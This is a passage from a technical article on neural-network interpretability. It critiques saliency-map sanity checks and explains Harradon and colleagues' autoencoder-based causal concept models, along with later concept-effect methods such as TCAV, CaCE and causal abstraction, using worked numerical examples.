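Learned weights still affect the picture through what the convolutional layers filter out, but how the final layers use the rest to choose a class has hardly any effect. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomised the fully connected layers above them, guided backpropagation produced almost the same picture as in the fully trained network. When they trained fewer of the convolutional layers, more of the background remained in the picture.

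### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a general test. An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random values in 17 stages, from the output down to the first layer. At each stage they compared the new saliency map with the original. They also randomised each layer on its own.

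| Method | Effect of scrambling the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient; Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional feature maps by their effect on the class score | The map changed |
| Gradient multiplied by the input; integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank image and the photograph | The object stayed visible, but the signs of the values changed |
| Guided backpropagation; Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it by Grad-CAM | The map did not change |

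In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing about which digit is which, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the network's answer. The researchers also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like those from guided backpropagation. For a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, the guided backpropagation pictures looked almost identical before and after randomisation.

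Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested it in *When Explanations Lie*, using 200 photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and it failed because its maps did not depend on the weights of the later layers. They also found a bug in the earlier code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even when the early layers were random. The corrected maps still did not change when the last layer was random. This is a serious failure for an explanation of a prediction, because the last layer determines which class the network chooses.

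### What the scrambling test can establish

Passing the test is weak evidence that a method works. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a map of random noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps are unrelated. The test therefore favours the gradient, whose maps are noisy.

Binder and colleagues also argue that even a perfect explanation should stay partly the same when the top layers are randomised, because the activations below them do not change. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake cannot affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the randomisation. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers preserve even more, and they found that class scores before and after randomising a layer were often correlated. They conclude that the test should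 not be the sole basis for ranking or rejecting methods. Guided backpropagation, which does badly on the test, beat the plain gradient when they covered the pixels that each method marked as important.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of photographs can make maps of trained and random networks look alike. Most ImageNet pictures contain one central object, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both show that object. They therefore placed photographs from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one from the first group. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

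This result shows that guided backpropagation can be sensitive to training, but it does not contradict Nie and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whose convolutional layers may have learned to filter out different objects, while Nie and colleagues compared different classes within one network. The comparison between classes also avoids much of the criticism of scrambling, since it leaves the network unchanged. It is reasonable for the pictures for different classes to be somewhat similar, but a picture that hardly changes between classes cannot explain why the network preferred one to another.

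### A unit that cancels a distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, raise a different objection, which applies even to a single unit with no pooling or ReLU. Suppose the input has two pixels. The first contains a signal $y$ plus the general lighting $\varepsilon$, and the second contains only the lighting:

$$x = y\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

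The lighting is a distractor, a part of the input that contains no information about $y$. A unit can recover $y$ by subtracting the second pixel from the first, so training gives it the weights $w = (1, -1)$. If $y$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, the input is (2.5, 2) and the activation is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5.

A deconvnet multiplies the activation by the weights and returns (0.5, −0.5). The signal was (0.5, 0), so half of the image comes from a pixel that contained no signal. The weights depend on the distractor the unit has to cancel. If the lighting affected the second pixel twice as strongly, the distractor's direction would be (1, 2) and the weights would have to be (1, −0.5), even though the signal would be the same.

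The weights alone therefore cannot reveal the signal's direction, which Kindermans and colleagues call the pattern. They estimate it from data by measuring how each pixel varies with the unit's output:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

If the lighting is independent of the signal, this gives $a = (1, 0)$. Multiplying it by the activation gives (0.5, 0), the correct result. Their method, PatternNet, replaces each unit's weights with its pattern during the reverse pass, using a separate estimate for cases where the ReLU is on.

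To see whether distractors matter in a real network, they subtracted each unit's estimated signal from its input in VGG-16 and measured how well the remainder could still predict the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict little. Beyond the first layers, estimating the signal from the weights, as the deconvnet does, was not much better than using random directions. Patterns learned from data did much better.

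However, the weights correctly describe how changing a pixel affects the activation. Brightening the second pixel by 0.1 lowers the activation by 0.1, even though that pixel contains no signal. The pattern describes how pixels vary with the unit's output in the data, so it can include pixels that the unit ignores. If a third pixel always equalled $y$ but had a weight of 0, its entry in the pattern would be 1. The example counts against the deconvnet because Zeiler and Fergus wanted to show the input pattern that caused an activation.

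PatternNet also produces pictures that depend little on the final layers. Sixt and colleagues found that the learned patterns in VGG-16 tend to point in a few dominant directions. After several layers, the reverse pass therefore produces nearly the same picture wherever it started. PatternAttribution, a related heatmap method from the paper that introduced PatternNet, failed the scrambling test.

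### Finding objects and mistakes

A picture that does not depend on the class may still locate the main object. Mahendran and Vedaldi used their pictures as the starting point for a program that separates objects from the background, and compared the results with outlines drawn by people on 4,276 images. Their baseline used the same blurred blob as the starting point for every image.

| Starting point | Overlap with the human outline (AlexNet) |
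|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 57.1% |
| Hybrid with both ReLU rules | 55.6% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% |
| Fixed blob | 46.3% |

The deconvnet was barely better than the blob, but it classified fewer pixels correctly (75.9% against 79.0%). The gradient and the hybrid nearly matched an earlier method that used more detailed labels. So the masks, which the deconvnet lacks, help to find the object.

Deconvnet pictures are probably more trustworthy for units near the input, where the signal passes through few layers and the unit's own filter accounts for more of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus based their diagnosis of AlexNet on projections from the first two layers, so these objections affect that diagnosis less than their descriptions of fifth-layer units.

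Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) defend a narrower use of such pictures in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They extend the image-recovery argument to several related methods, though they do not test the deconvnet. They show that the argument holds even if the random weights are not normally distributed, as long as no direction is more likely than another. They also found that deleting most of the weights in the upper layers damaged the pictures far more than randomising them did, so the pictures are sensitive to some changes in those layers.

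Zheng and colleagues interpret the pictures as showing which input information the network uses, rather than how much each pixel matters. This seems right for the parts of the input that disappear, such as the leaves and branches behind a bird, which faded from trained VGG-16's picture and suggest that the network had filtered them out. It is less clear that what remains affected the decision, since a random network's picture retains almost everything.

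They also use the pictures for debugging. They started the reverse pass from successive layers to trace how a network came to classify a magnifying glass as a bathtub. Across these layers, the background faded while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. In another experiment, they fed guided backpropagation pictures back into a classifier. Its original answer was more likely to be correct when it responded similarly to the picture and the original image. Unlike a projection, this experiment measures how the network uses the information in the picture.

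The main findings from 2016 to 2019 still hold, but researchers now rely less on the scrambling test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check and cites Binder and colleagues' criticisms of it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails.

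## How does a causal concept model work?

To build a causal concept model, researchers change concepts inside the network and record what happens to its predictions. They experiment on the layers between a unit and the output, which optimised images and projections both leave out. Harradon and colleagues published an early model of this kind in 2018. They worked at Charles River Analytics, one of 11 teams developing explainable systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* by Gunning and Aha.

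The team wanted to answer questions such as how likely a self-driving car would have been to turn right if there had been no pedestrian in the image.

### Why the variables are neither pixels nor neurons

A causal model needs variables that someone can change. Pixels can be changed, and the gradient estimates how a small change to each one would affect the output. Harradon and colleagues argue that this estimate holds only for changes so small that the network behaves like a weighted sum. Suppose a score equals the input $x$ up to a limit of 1 and stays at 1 above it. At $x = 3$ the gradient is 0, yet setting $x$ to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. They add that adversarial examples suggest a network's response to tiny pixel changes has little to do with anything a person would recognise.

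*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective on the project, describes a different problem with larger changes to pixels. Someone might want to know whether a system would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothing, but the system's inputs are pixels, and no pixel represents clothing.

Researchers can easily change a network's neurons, so the network is already a causal model of itself, but a neuron's effect means little to someone who doesn't know what the neuron responds to. Harradon and colleagues also argue that a network's own activations are not a special set of variables. For example, a researcher could add two layers that cancel each other out. For activations of 3 and 1, the first new layer outputs their sum and difference, 4 and 2. The second outputs half the sum and half the difference of 4 and 2, which gives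 3 and 1 again. The network's answers stay the same, but the researcher would find different units in the first new layer.

Researchers can choose variables that people understand, provided these preserve the network's behaviour. Ideally, a concept model would give the same outputs as the full network for the same inputs, and would respond the same way when someone changes the input. Harradon and colleagues also wanted the concepts to be few, to occupy connected areas of the image with consistent visual features, and to contain all the information the network needs for its task.

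### Autoencoders at several layers

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from the code. Harradon and colleagues inserted autoencoders at several layers of an image classifier. Each encoder, $c_\theta$, turns a layer's activations, $a$, into a set of coded maps, each of which is a candidate concept. The decoder, $d_\theta$, turns the maps back into activations, which continue through the rest of the classifier.

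Training the autoencoder minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \lambda_{\text{shallow}} L_{\text{shallow}} + \lambda_{\text{deep}} L_{\text{deep}} + \lambda_{\text{interp}} L_{\text{interp}}$$

The shallow loss measures how far the reconstructed activations are from the originals. It is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences:

$$L_{\text{shallow}} = \|d_\theta(c_\theta(a)) - a\|_1$$

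If the activations are (4, 0, 2) and the reconstruction is (3, 0, 2.5), the shallow loss is 1.5.

The deep loss measures how much the reconstruction changes the classification. Let $r(a)$ be the probabilities that the rest of the network computes from the activations. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

$$L_{\text{deep}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(r(a)\,\|\,r(d_\theta(c_\theta(a)))\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

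If the reconstruction lowers the pedestrian probability from 88% to 80%, the deep loss is 0.02. If it lowers the probability from 88% to 50%, the loss is 0.33. Harradon and colleagues gave this loss much more weight than the shallow one. The autoencoder can therefore alter the activations slightly to get a code that is easier to interpret, as long as the classification hardly changes.

The interpretability loss combines a term that favours maps that are mostly zero, a total-variation penalty like the one used in activation maximisation, and a cross-entropy term. The paper gives no formulas for these terms. The loss is meant to produce smooth maps that are independent of one another, but a map can be smooth and mostly zero without matching anything a person would recognise.

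The researchers adjusted the three weights by factors of ten until the output "seemed reasonable", which took one or two rounds per dataset. Their judgement therefore had some influence on which concepts emerged, and they do not report whether other weights would have produced different concepts.

The design builds on an autoencoder from *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017), which extracts a few concepts from one layer and uses them to reproduce the network's prediction. According to Harradon and colleagues, that method requires a weighted sum of the concepts to match the classification. This would be hard in an early layer, because adding up simple edges is unlikely to identify a bird. The deep loss avoids this by running the reconstruction through the network's own later layers.

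Harradon and colleagues trained the autoencoder nearest the input first, then trained the next one with the first inserted in the network. They report using three or four per network, although their results for one pedestrian detector list five levels. Researchers have since applied a related method, sparse autoencoders, to language models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to vision models and tests the features by intervention.

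### Switching concepts off

Harradon and colleagues intervene on the codes rather than the original activations because activations in the same layer are related in complicated ways, and changing one alone can produce a combination that no image would. Suppose two activations are always equal. If both are 5 for a photograph, setting the first to zero gives (0, 5), and the network's response to this impossible combination may be misleading. An autoencoder could represent the pair with a single code, 5, which the decoder copies to both places. Setting the code to zero gives (0, 0), which real photographs can produce. Using codes also reduces the number of interventions to consider.

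The experiment works as follows:

1. Run a training image through the network with the autoencoders in place.
2. At each autoencoder, set each coded map to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others.
3. Decode the result and let the change affect the later layers, including their coded maps.
4. Average each map into one number, and sort the numbers into two bins, which we can call "low" and "high". Leave out maps that hardly vary, since many are always zero.
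5. Record these values and the interventions, and repeat for many images.

With 14 active maps, a run would switch off 1.4 of them on average, and about 23% of runs would leave them all on. The maps are chosen at random, so the choice doesn't depend on what the photograph contains. In the earlier example, the feet unit looked important only because it was active alongside the outline unit, and switching maps off at random removes that correlation.

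Harradon and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian network to the records. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable giving its probabilities for every combination of the variables that point to it (its parents). Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete set of values:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

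Intervening on a variable deletes its own table and fixes its value, but leaves the other tables as they were.

In Harradon and colleagues' model, the arrows run from the image's label to the concepts in the shallowest autoencoder, then to the concepts in the next, and so on to the output. The researchers took the arrows from the order of the layers and learned only the probabilities, although *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as learning the causal structure.

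Averaging the maps and using only two bins keeps the tables small. A concept with ten parents needs a table with $2^{10}$ = 1,024 rows if each parent has two values, and over a million rows if each has four. The researchers say that two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data under the model. This is a weak justification, because data with fewer possible values are easier to predict. If the bins are equally common, a random guess is right half the time with two bins and a quarter of the time with four.

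### The expected causal effect

To rank the concepts, Harradon and colleagues first define the effect of setting a concept $C$ to a value $c$:

$$\text{Effect}(c \to y, Z) = P(y \mid do(c), Z_C) - P(y \mid Z_C)$$

Here $y$ is an output, such as "pedestrian", and $Z$ is everything the researcher has observed. $Z_C$ is the part of $Z$ that is not downstream of $C$. $Z_C$ has to leave out the output, because if we know the output was "pedestrian", its probability is 1 and no intervention could appear to change it.

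They then average the effect over the concept's possible values, weighting each value by its probability given all the evidence, including the output:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Effect}] = \sum_c P(C = c \mid Z)\,\text{Effect}(c \to y, Z)$$

Suppose a concept is present in half of all photographs, so $P(C{=}1) = 0.5$. The probability of "pedestrian" is 0.9 when someone switches the concept on and 0.3 when they switch it off. If nothing else influences both the concept and the output, the overall probability of "pedestrian" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The effect of switching the concept on is therefore 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, and the effect of switching it off is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

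With no evidence, both values have a weight of 0.5 and the expected effect is 0, even though the concept makes a large difference. This is because each effect is a deviation from the average, and such deviations always cancel out.

Suppose we observe that the network answered "pedestrian". It gives this answer in 60% of all cases, and the concept is also present in 45% of all cases, so $P(C{=}1 \mid y) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75$. The expected effect becomes 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. It changed because the observation made the value with the positive effect more likely, not because the concept became more influential.

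The usual measure of a causal effect compares switching the concept on with switching it off, which gives 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 whatever the evidence. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) uses this comparison. *Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) subtracts an average but reports the effect of each value separately, so +0.3 and −0.3 do not cancel.

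When the output is the only evidence and nothing else influences both it and the concept, Harradon and colleagues' measure simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Effect}] = \frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{P(y)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the concept is present and $d$ is the usual measure of its effect. In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.15.

Because the formula squares $d$, the score does not show whether the concept raises or lowers the probability. A concept that lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 also scores 0.15. Squaring also exaggerates the differences between concepts, since halving $d$ alone cuts the score to a quarter. The score also depends on how common the concept is. If only 5% of photographs contained the concept in the example, its score would fall from 0.15 to 0.05, even though switching it on or off would still change the probability by the same amount.

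Removing the head would lower the probability by 0.6, but the measure does not give this figure directly. If the only evidence is that the head is present, the expected effect is +0.3, which compares the photograph with an average one.

The paper's explanation is also inconsistent with its formula. Harradon and colleagues write that once we observe one answer from a network with two possible answers, every concept's effect on the other answer is zero, but their formula gives an effect of −0.15 on "no pedestrian" in this example.

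### Pedestrians and birds

Harradon and colleagues tried the method on three networks. They applied VGG19, a 19-layer relative of VGG16, to photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They applied VGG16 and JN6, a small network of their own with six convolutional layers, to the Inria pedestrian dataset.

The paper gives effect sizes only for VGG16 on pedestrians, averaged over the dataset. The table shows the highest-ranked concept at each level and the one that seemed to respond to feet. Level 0 is nearest the input.

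| Level | Concept | Expected causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Feature 6 (no name or picture given) | 0.175 |
| 3 | Feature 3 (person's outline) | 0.097 |
| 2 | Feature 10 (no name or picture given) | 0.057 |
| 1 | Feature 3 (no name or picture given) | 0.028 |
| 0 | Feature 27 (no name or picture given) | 0.017 |
| 3 | Feature 28 (feet) | 0.0007 |

The reader therefore knows nothing about the concept with the largest effect. The researchers say they left out further results for lack of space.

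The outline scores over 130 times as much as the feet, but part of this gap may come from the measure. If each concept were present half the time, the network answered "pedestrian" half the time, and the simplified formula applied, the scores would correspond to differences of about 0.44 for the outline and 0.04 for the feet, a ratio of about 12. These figures are only illustrative, because the paper doesn't give the real frequencies or specify what evidence it used for the averages. They still suggest that the feet mattered much less than the outline.

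The highest score at each level falls steadily towards the input. In this model, earlier concepts can affect the output only through later ones, so their scores can be lower without the concepts being less important. For example, if an edge raises the probability of an outline by 0.5, and an outline raises the probability of "pedestrian" by 0.6, the edge raises the probability of "pedestrian" by only 0.3 along that path. Comparing concepts within a level is safer, as with the outline and the feet.

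### Naming a concept from similar images

To name a concept, Harradon and colleagues displayed a photograph next to its coded map and its nearest neighbours. The neighbours are the images whose maps for the same concept have the smallest L1 distance from the original map. If all the maps are bright around the feet, "feet" is a reasonable name. For the birds, they identified one concept as heads and another as body colour.

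Like the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, the neighbours may share several features, so the concept can be named after the wrong one. The "head" concept came from the shallowest of the bird network's autoencoders, so it may respond to a simpler feature that birds' heads share, such as a rounded edge.

The distance also depends on position. Suppose the map for one photograph is (5, 0, 0), with a head on the left, and the map for another is (0, 0, 5), with a head on the right. The distance between them is 10, but the distance from the first map to (0, 0, 0), where there is no head, is only 5. The nearest neighbours therefore tend to show the concept in the same place, and may give a misleading impression of how consistent the concept is. Only the researchers checked the names.

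### Does the causal model match the network?

The paper does not test whether its Bayesian network predicts what the real network would do. A straightforward test would be to switch off concepts in new photographs and compare the predicted change in the output with the actual change. Nor does the paper report how often the network with autoencoders gives the same answer as the original. An effect of 0.097 might therefore partly reflect errors in the autoencoders or the Bayesian network.

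The Bayesian network's behaviour probably differs somewhat from the real network's, because averaging a map discards the location and shape of the response. The maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have an average of 2, but the first might be a strong response to one head and the second a weak response to texture across the whole image. The later layers of the real network can respond differently to these two maps, while the Bayesian network treats them as identical.

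The researchers only switched concepts off, but calculating the expected effect also requires the probability of the output when a concept is switched on. The Bayesian network estimates this probability from photographs in which the concept was already active. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the model's arrows and tables account for everything else those photographs have in common.

Zeroing a whole map is also a coarse intervention. In a photograph of two people, it removes the head concept from both, so it cannot show whether one head would have been enough. Harradon and colleagues zeroed whole maps because their autoencoders keep the spatial layout of the image instead of compressing it into a short list of numbers. They hoped to replace these autoencoders with variational ones that discard irrelevant details of the layout.

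A zero activation may not mean "absent" either. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model and lists alternatives, such as the component's average activation or its activation on a different input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can harm a prediction. "Deletion" removes information that the network needs, while "spoofing" inserts misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or as unlike anything in its training data.

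To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's activation with whichever constant does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model that had to complete sentences with the right person's name. For the median component, this did 11.1% as much damage as setting the activation to zero, so most of the apparent importance of these components came from the choice of zero. In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages.

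This criticism applies less strongly to Harradon and colleagues' codes than to ordinary activations. They want to know what would happen if a concept were absent, and zero is the right value if the code is zero when the concept is absent. This is plausible because the sparsity loss pushes the maps towards zero in most places. But the researchers did not check it, and removing one concept while leaving related ones in place could still produce a combination that no photograph would, such as a face without a head. In recent work with labelled concepts, Rountree and colleagues train the network itself to represent an absent concept with values close to zero.

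### Does it help people?

Harradon and colleagues did not compare their method with any other or test it on users. Some evidence of this kind exists for the autoencoder they built on. Qi and colleagues introduced several measures of explanation quality that need no human judges. A later account, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports that this autoencoder reproduced the classifier's output almost perfectly and helped people distinguish between similar-looking seagulls. These results do not carry over to the 2018 model, which has different losses and adds a Bayesian network.

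The Charles River team later gave 22 users of a pedestrian detector explanations based on a causal model (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*). The explanations increased people's trust in the system and their acceptance of it, but did not make them better at predicting its answers. This is discouraging because people who trust a system more without understanding it better may rely on it when it is wrong.

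In a later study with a better result, Druce and colleagues report that causal explanations helped people understand an AI teammate in the video game StarCraft II and play better with it. However, the variables in the study's causal model, such as the number of enemies in part of the map, could appear directly in an explanation. The study supports causal explanations, but provides little evidence about concepts that an autoencoder extracts from a network.

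Druce and colleagues also concluded that an accurate causal model is not enough to explain a decision, because many changes could have altered the decision. They borrow an example from philosophy in which some flowers die because nobody waters them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but people consider only the gardener's inaction relevant. A ranking by effect size does not make this distinction.

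### Masked and altered images

Another group (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the method to partly masked or deliberately altered images in *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking*. They reused the three losses and the expected causal effect. They measured the effect of zeroing a coded map, then repeated the measurement after randomly masking 10% of each image or adding adversarial noise. They generated the noise mainly with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that most increases the network's error.

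They used networks trained on chest X-rays, on ImageNet and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives the coded map with the largest effect in each network.

| Images | Unaltered | 10% masked | FGSM noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.0138 | −0.000012 | −0.000006 |
| ImageNet | 0.0089 | 0.000072 | −0.000289 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0005 | −0.000019 | −0.000008 |

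The measured effect almost disappeared in every case. Yang and colleagues conclude that the measure is a robust index for understanding networks and could be used to detect adversarial examples. The results show that it is sensitive to changes in the image, but not that it can detect an attack, because harmless random masking had much the same result. The sign of the effect doesn't distinguish masking from attacks either. On the chest X-rays, masking and FGSM both gave small negative values, while two of the other three attacks gave small positive ones. The paper gives no detection rate or margins of error, so values this close to zero could be noise.

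Yang and colleagues also tried to validate their version by repeating the bird experiment with VGG19. They obtained an expected effect of 0.0076 for one concept and considered this sufficient. But Harradon and colleagues had published only pictures of the bird concepts, with no effect sizes, so the new figure could not be compared with an earlier one.

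## How have later methods measured a concept's effect on the output?

Harradon and colleagues extracted concepts from a network and then tried to name them. Most later methods start from a named concept, such as "striped". This avoids guessing at names, but researchers then have to find out whether and where the network represents the concept, and whether the output depends on it.

### TCAV: moving along a concept's direction

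Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a researcher collects a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The researcher then trains a probe, or simple classifier, on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector, $v$, is the direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

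TCAV then calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. If $f(x)$ is the layer's activations for photograph $x$, and $h$ is the function that the rest of the network uses to turn them into the score, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive, regardless of its size. Suppose the layer has two activations and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (0, 0.5), (0.1, 0) and (1, −1), the sensitivities are 2.0, 0.4, 0.06 and −0.2. Three of the four are positive, so the score is 0.75.

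Two random sets of photographs would also produce a direction, but it would be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, this test removed a high score for "dotted" on zebras.

The concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "female" for aprons. With only 30 example pictures per concept, TCAV also showed that arms mattered to the "dumbbell" class. An earlier DeepDream image, made by activation maximisation, had shown an arm holding a dumbbell, and TCAV was used to test the hypothesis this suggested.

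To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The captions were reliable for some networks and partly or wholly random for others. A network that still classified photographs well without captions must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. When 50 crowd workers looked at saliency maps for two of the networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

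A TCAV score does not show how the output would change if a concept such as stripes were absent. It uses the gradient, which describes only small changes, and it discards the size of the effect.

### CaCE and the problem of confounding

The direction TCAV finds for a concept can also reflect other things that often appear with it. Goyal and colleagues point out that if bicycles and cars often appear together in the training photographs, "car" may seem to explain a bicycle classifier's predictions even if the classifier ignores cars.

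Their alternative, the causal concept effect (CaCE), is the on-minus-off comparison described earlier, averaged over images:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C{=}1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C{=}0)]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $f$ is the classifier, and everything else about the image stays the same.

To test this, Goyal and colleagues drew images of a single bar and trained small networks to classify it as horizontal or vertical. The bar was red or green, and they controlled how often each colour went with each orientation. They could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they could measure the effect of colour exactly. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The trained network still did not use colour, so the CaCE was 0, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

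For example, suppose a layer has one activation for orientation and another for colour, and the "horizontal" score depends only on orientation, so its gradient is (1, 0). Because most red bars are horizontal, the probe that separates red from green may learn the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is partly orientation. The sensitivity is then 0.6 for every image and the TCAV score is 1.0, although changing only the colour would not affect the "horizontal" score.

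The results for other colour biases were similar. The table also gives the difference in output between red and green bars without any intervention.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect of colour | Effect estimated with an image generator | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
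| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, because its score does not measure effect size and its neutral value is 0.5. A network that responded to colour very weakly but always in the same direction would also score 1.0. Still, a reader who takes a high TCAV score to mean a concept is important would be badly wrong about the network in the first row.

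Most photographs cannot be redrawn like the bars. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a network to generate images from a random code, a class label and a value for the concept. They generated pairs of images that had the same code and label but differed in the concept, and compared the classifier's outputs. This worked well for the bars, as the table shows. But when they started from real test images instead of random codes, the estimate in the last row was 0.30, about half the true effect.

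For real faces, nobody knows the true effect. In one case, a classifier gave a 0.88 probability of "woman" for a person with glasses and 0.40 for the generated version without them, an estimated effect of 0.48. The generator might have changed more than the glasses, since it learned from photographs in which glasses and gender were strongly correlated. Goyal and colleagues checked their results for blonde hair against another image generator and found close agreement, but both generators could share the same bias. For text, people can write the altered versions, as they did for the CEBaB benchmark.

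CaCE needs only the classifier's output. It can show that glasses matter to a prediction without showing whether any unit represents them.

### Causal abstraction: swapping internal states

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) express a hypothesis about the steps a network follows as a small causal model. They then test whether a particular location inside the network behaves like a variable in that model.

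Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$, stores the result at a location $L$, and then adds $z$. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at $L$ with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If $L$ stores $x + y$, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Other hypotheses about $L$ predict different answers:

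| What $L$ contributes to the output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 |
| $x + y$ | 12 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 |

Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. If the network and the small model agree for every pair of inputs, and the same holds for the model's other variables, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. With numbers from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so a computer can check them all. For photographs or sentences, researchers can only test a sample.

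The swap provides more information than ablation because it tests what a location represents as well as whether it matters. It also avoids choosing an arbitrary value such as zero, since the new activations come from a real input. The combination can still be unnatural because the rest of the network is processing a different input. A probe trained on $L$ would provide weaker evidence, because it might find $x + y$ there even if no later layer used that sum.

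Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not" in tricky ways. The causal model compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. A network based on the language model BERT was right 88% of the time, and swaps showed that it partly followed this structure. A simpler network was right 46% of the time and showed no sign of following it.

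Concepts often have no location of their own, because each one is spread over many neurons that also represent other things. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to cover this case. The researcher rewrites the activations in terms of new variables, swaps one variable's value for its value on another input, and converts the result back into activations. For example, activations of 3 and 1 have a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. Replacing only the sum, with 10 from another input, changes both activations, to 6 and 4. The theory also allows for partial matches, which researchers can measure by how often the network and the small model agree after a swap.

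The main practical difficulty is that someone has to propose the small model. This is feasible for arithmetic or formal logic, where people know an algorithm for the task, but few people could write down the steps for recognising a pedestrian.

### Minimal sets of concepts

Effects measured one concept at a time can miss concepts that substitute for one another, such as the head and feet in the earlier example of a detector that needs only one of them. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts instead. They define two kinds:

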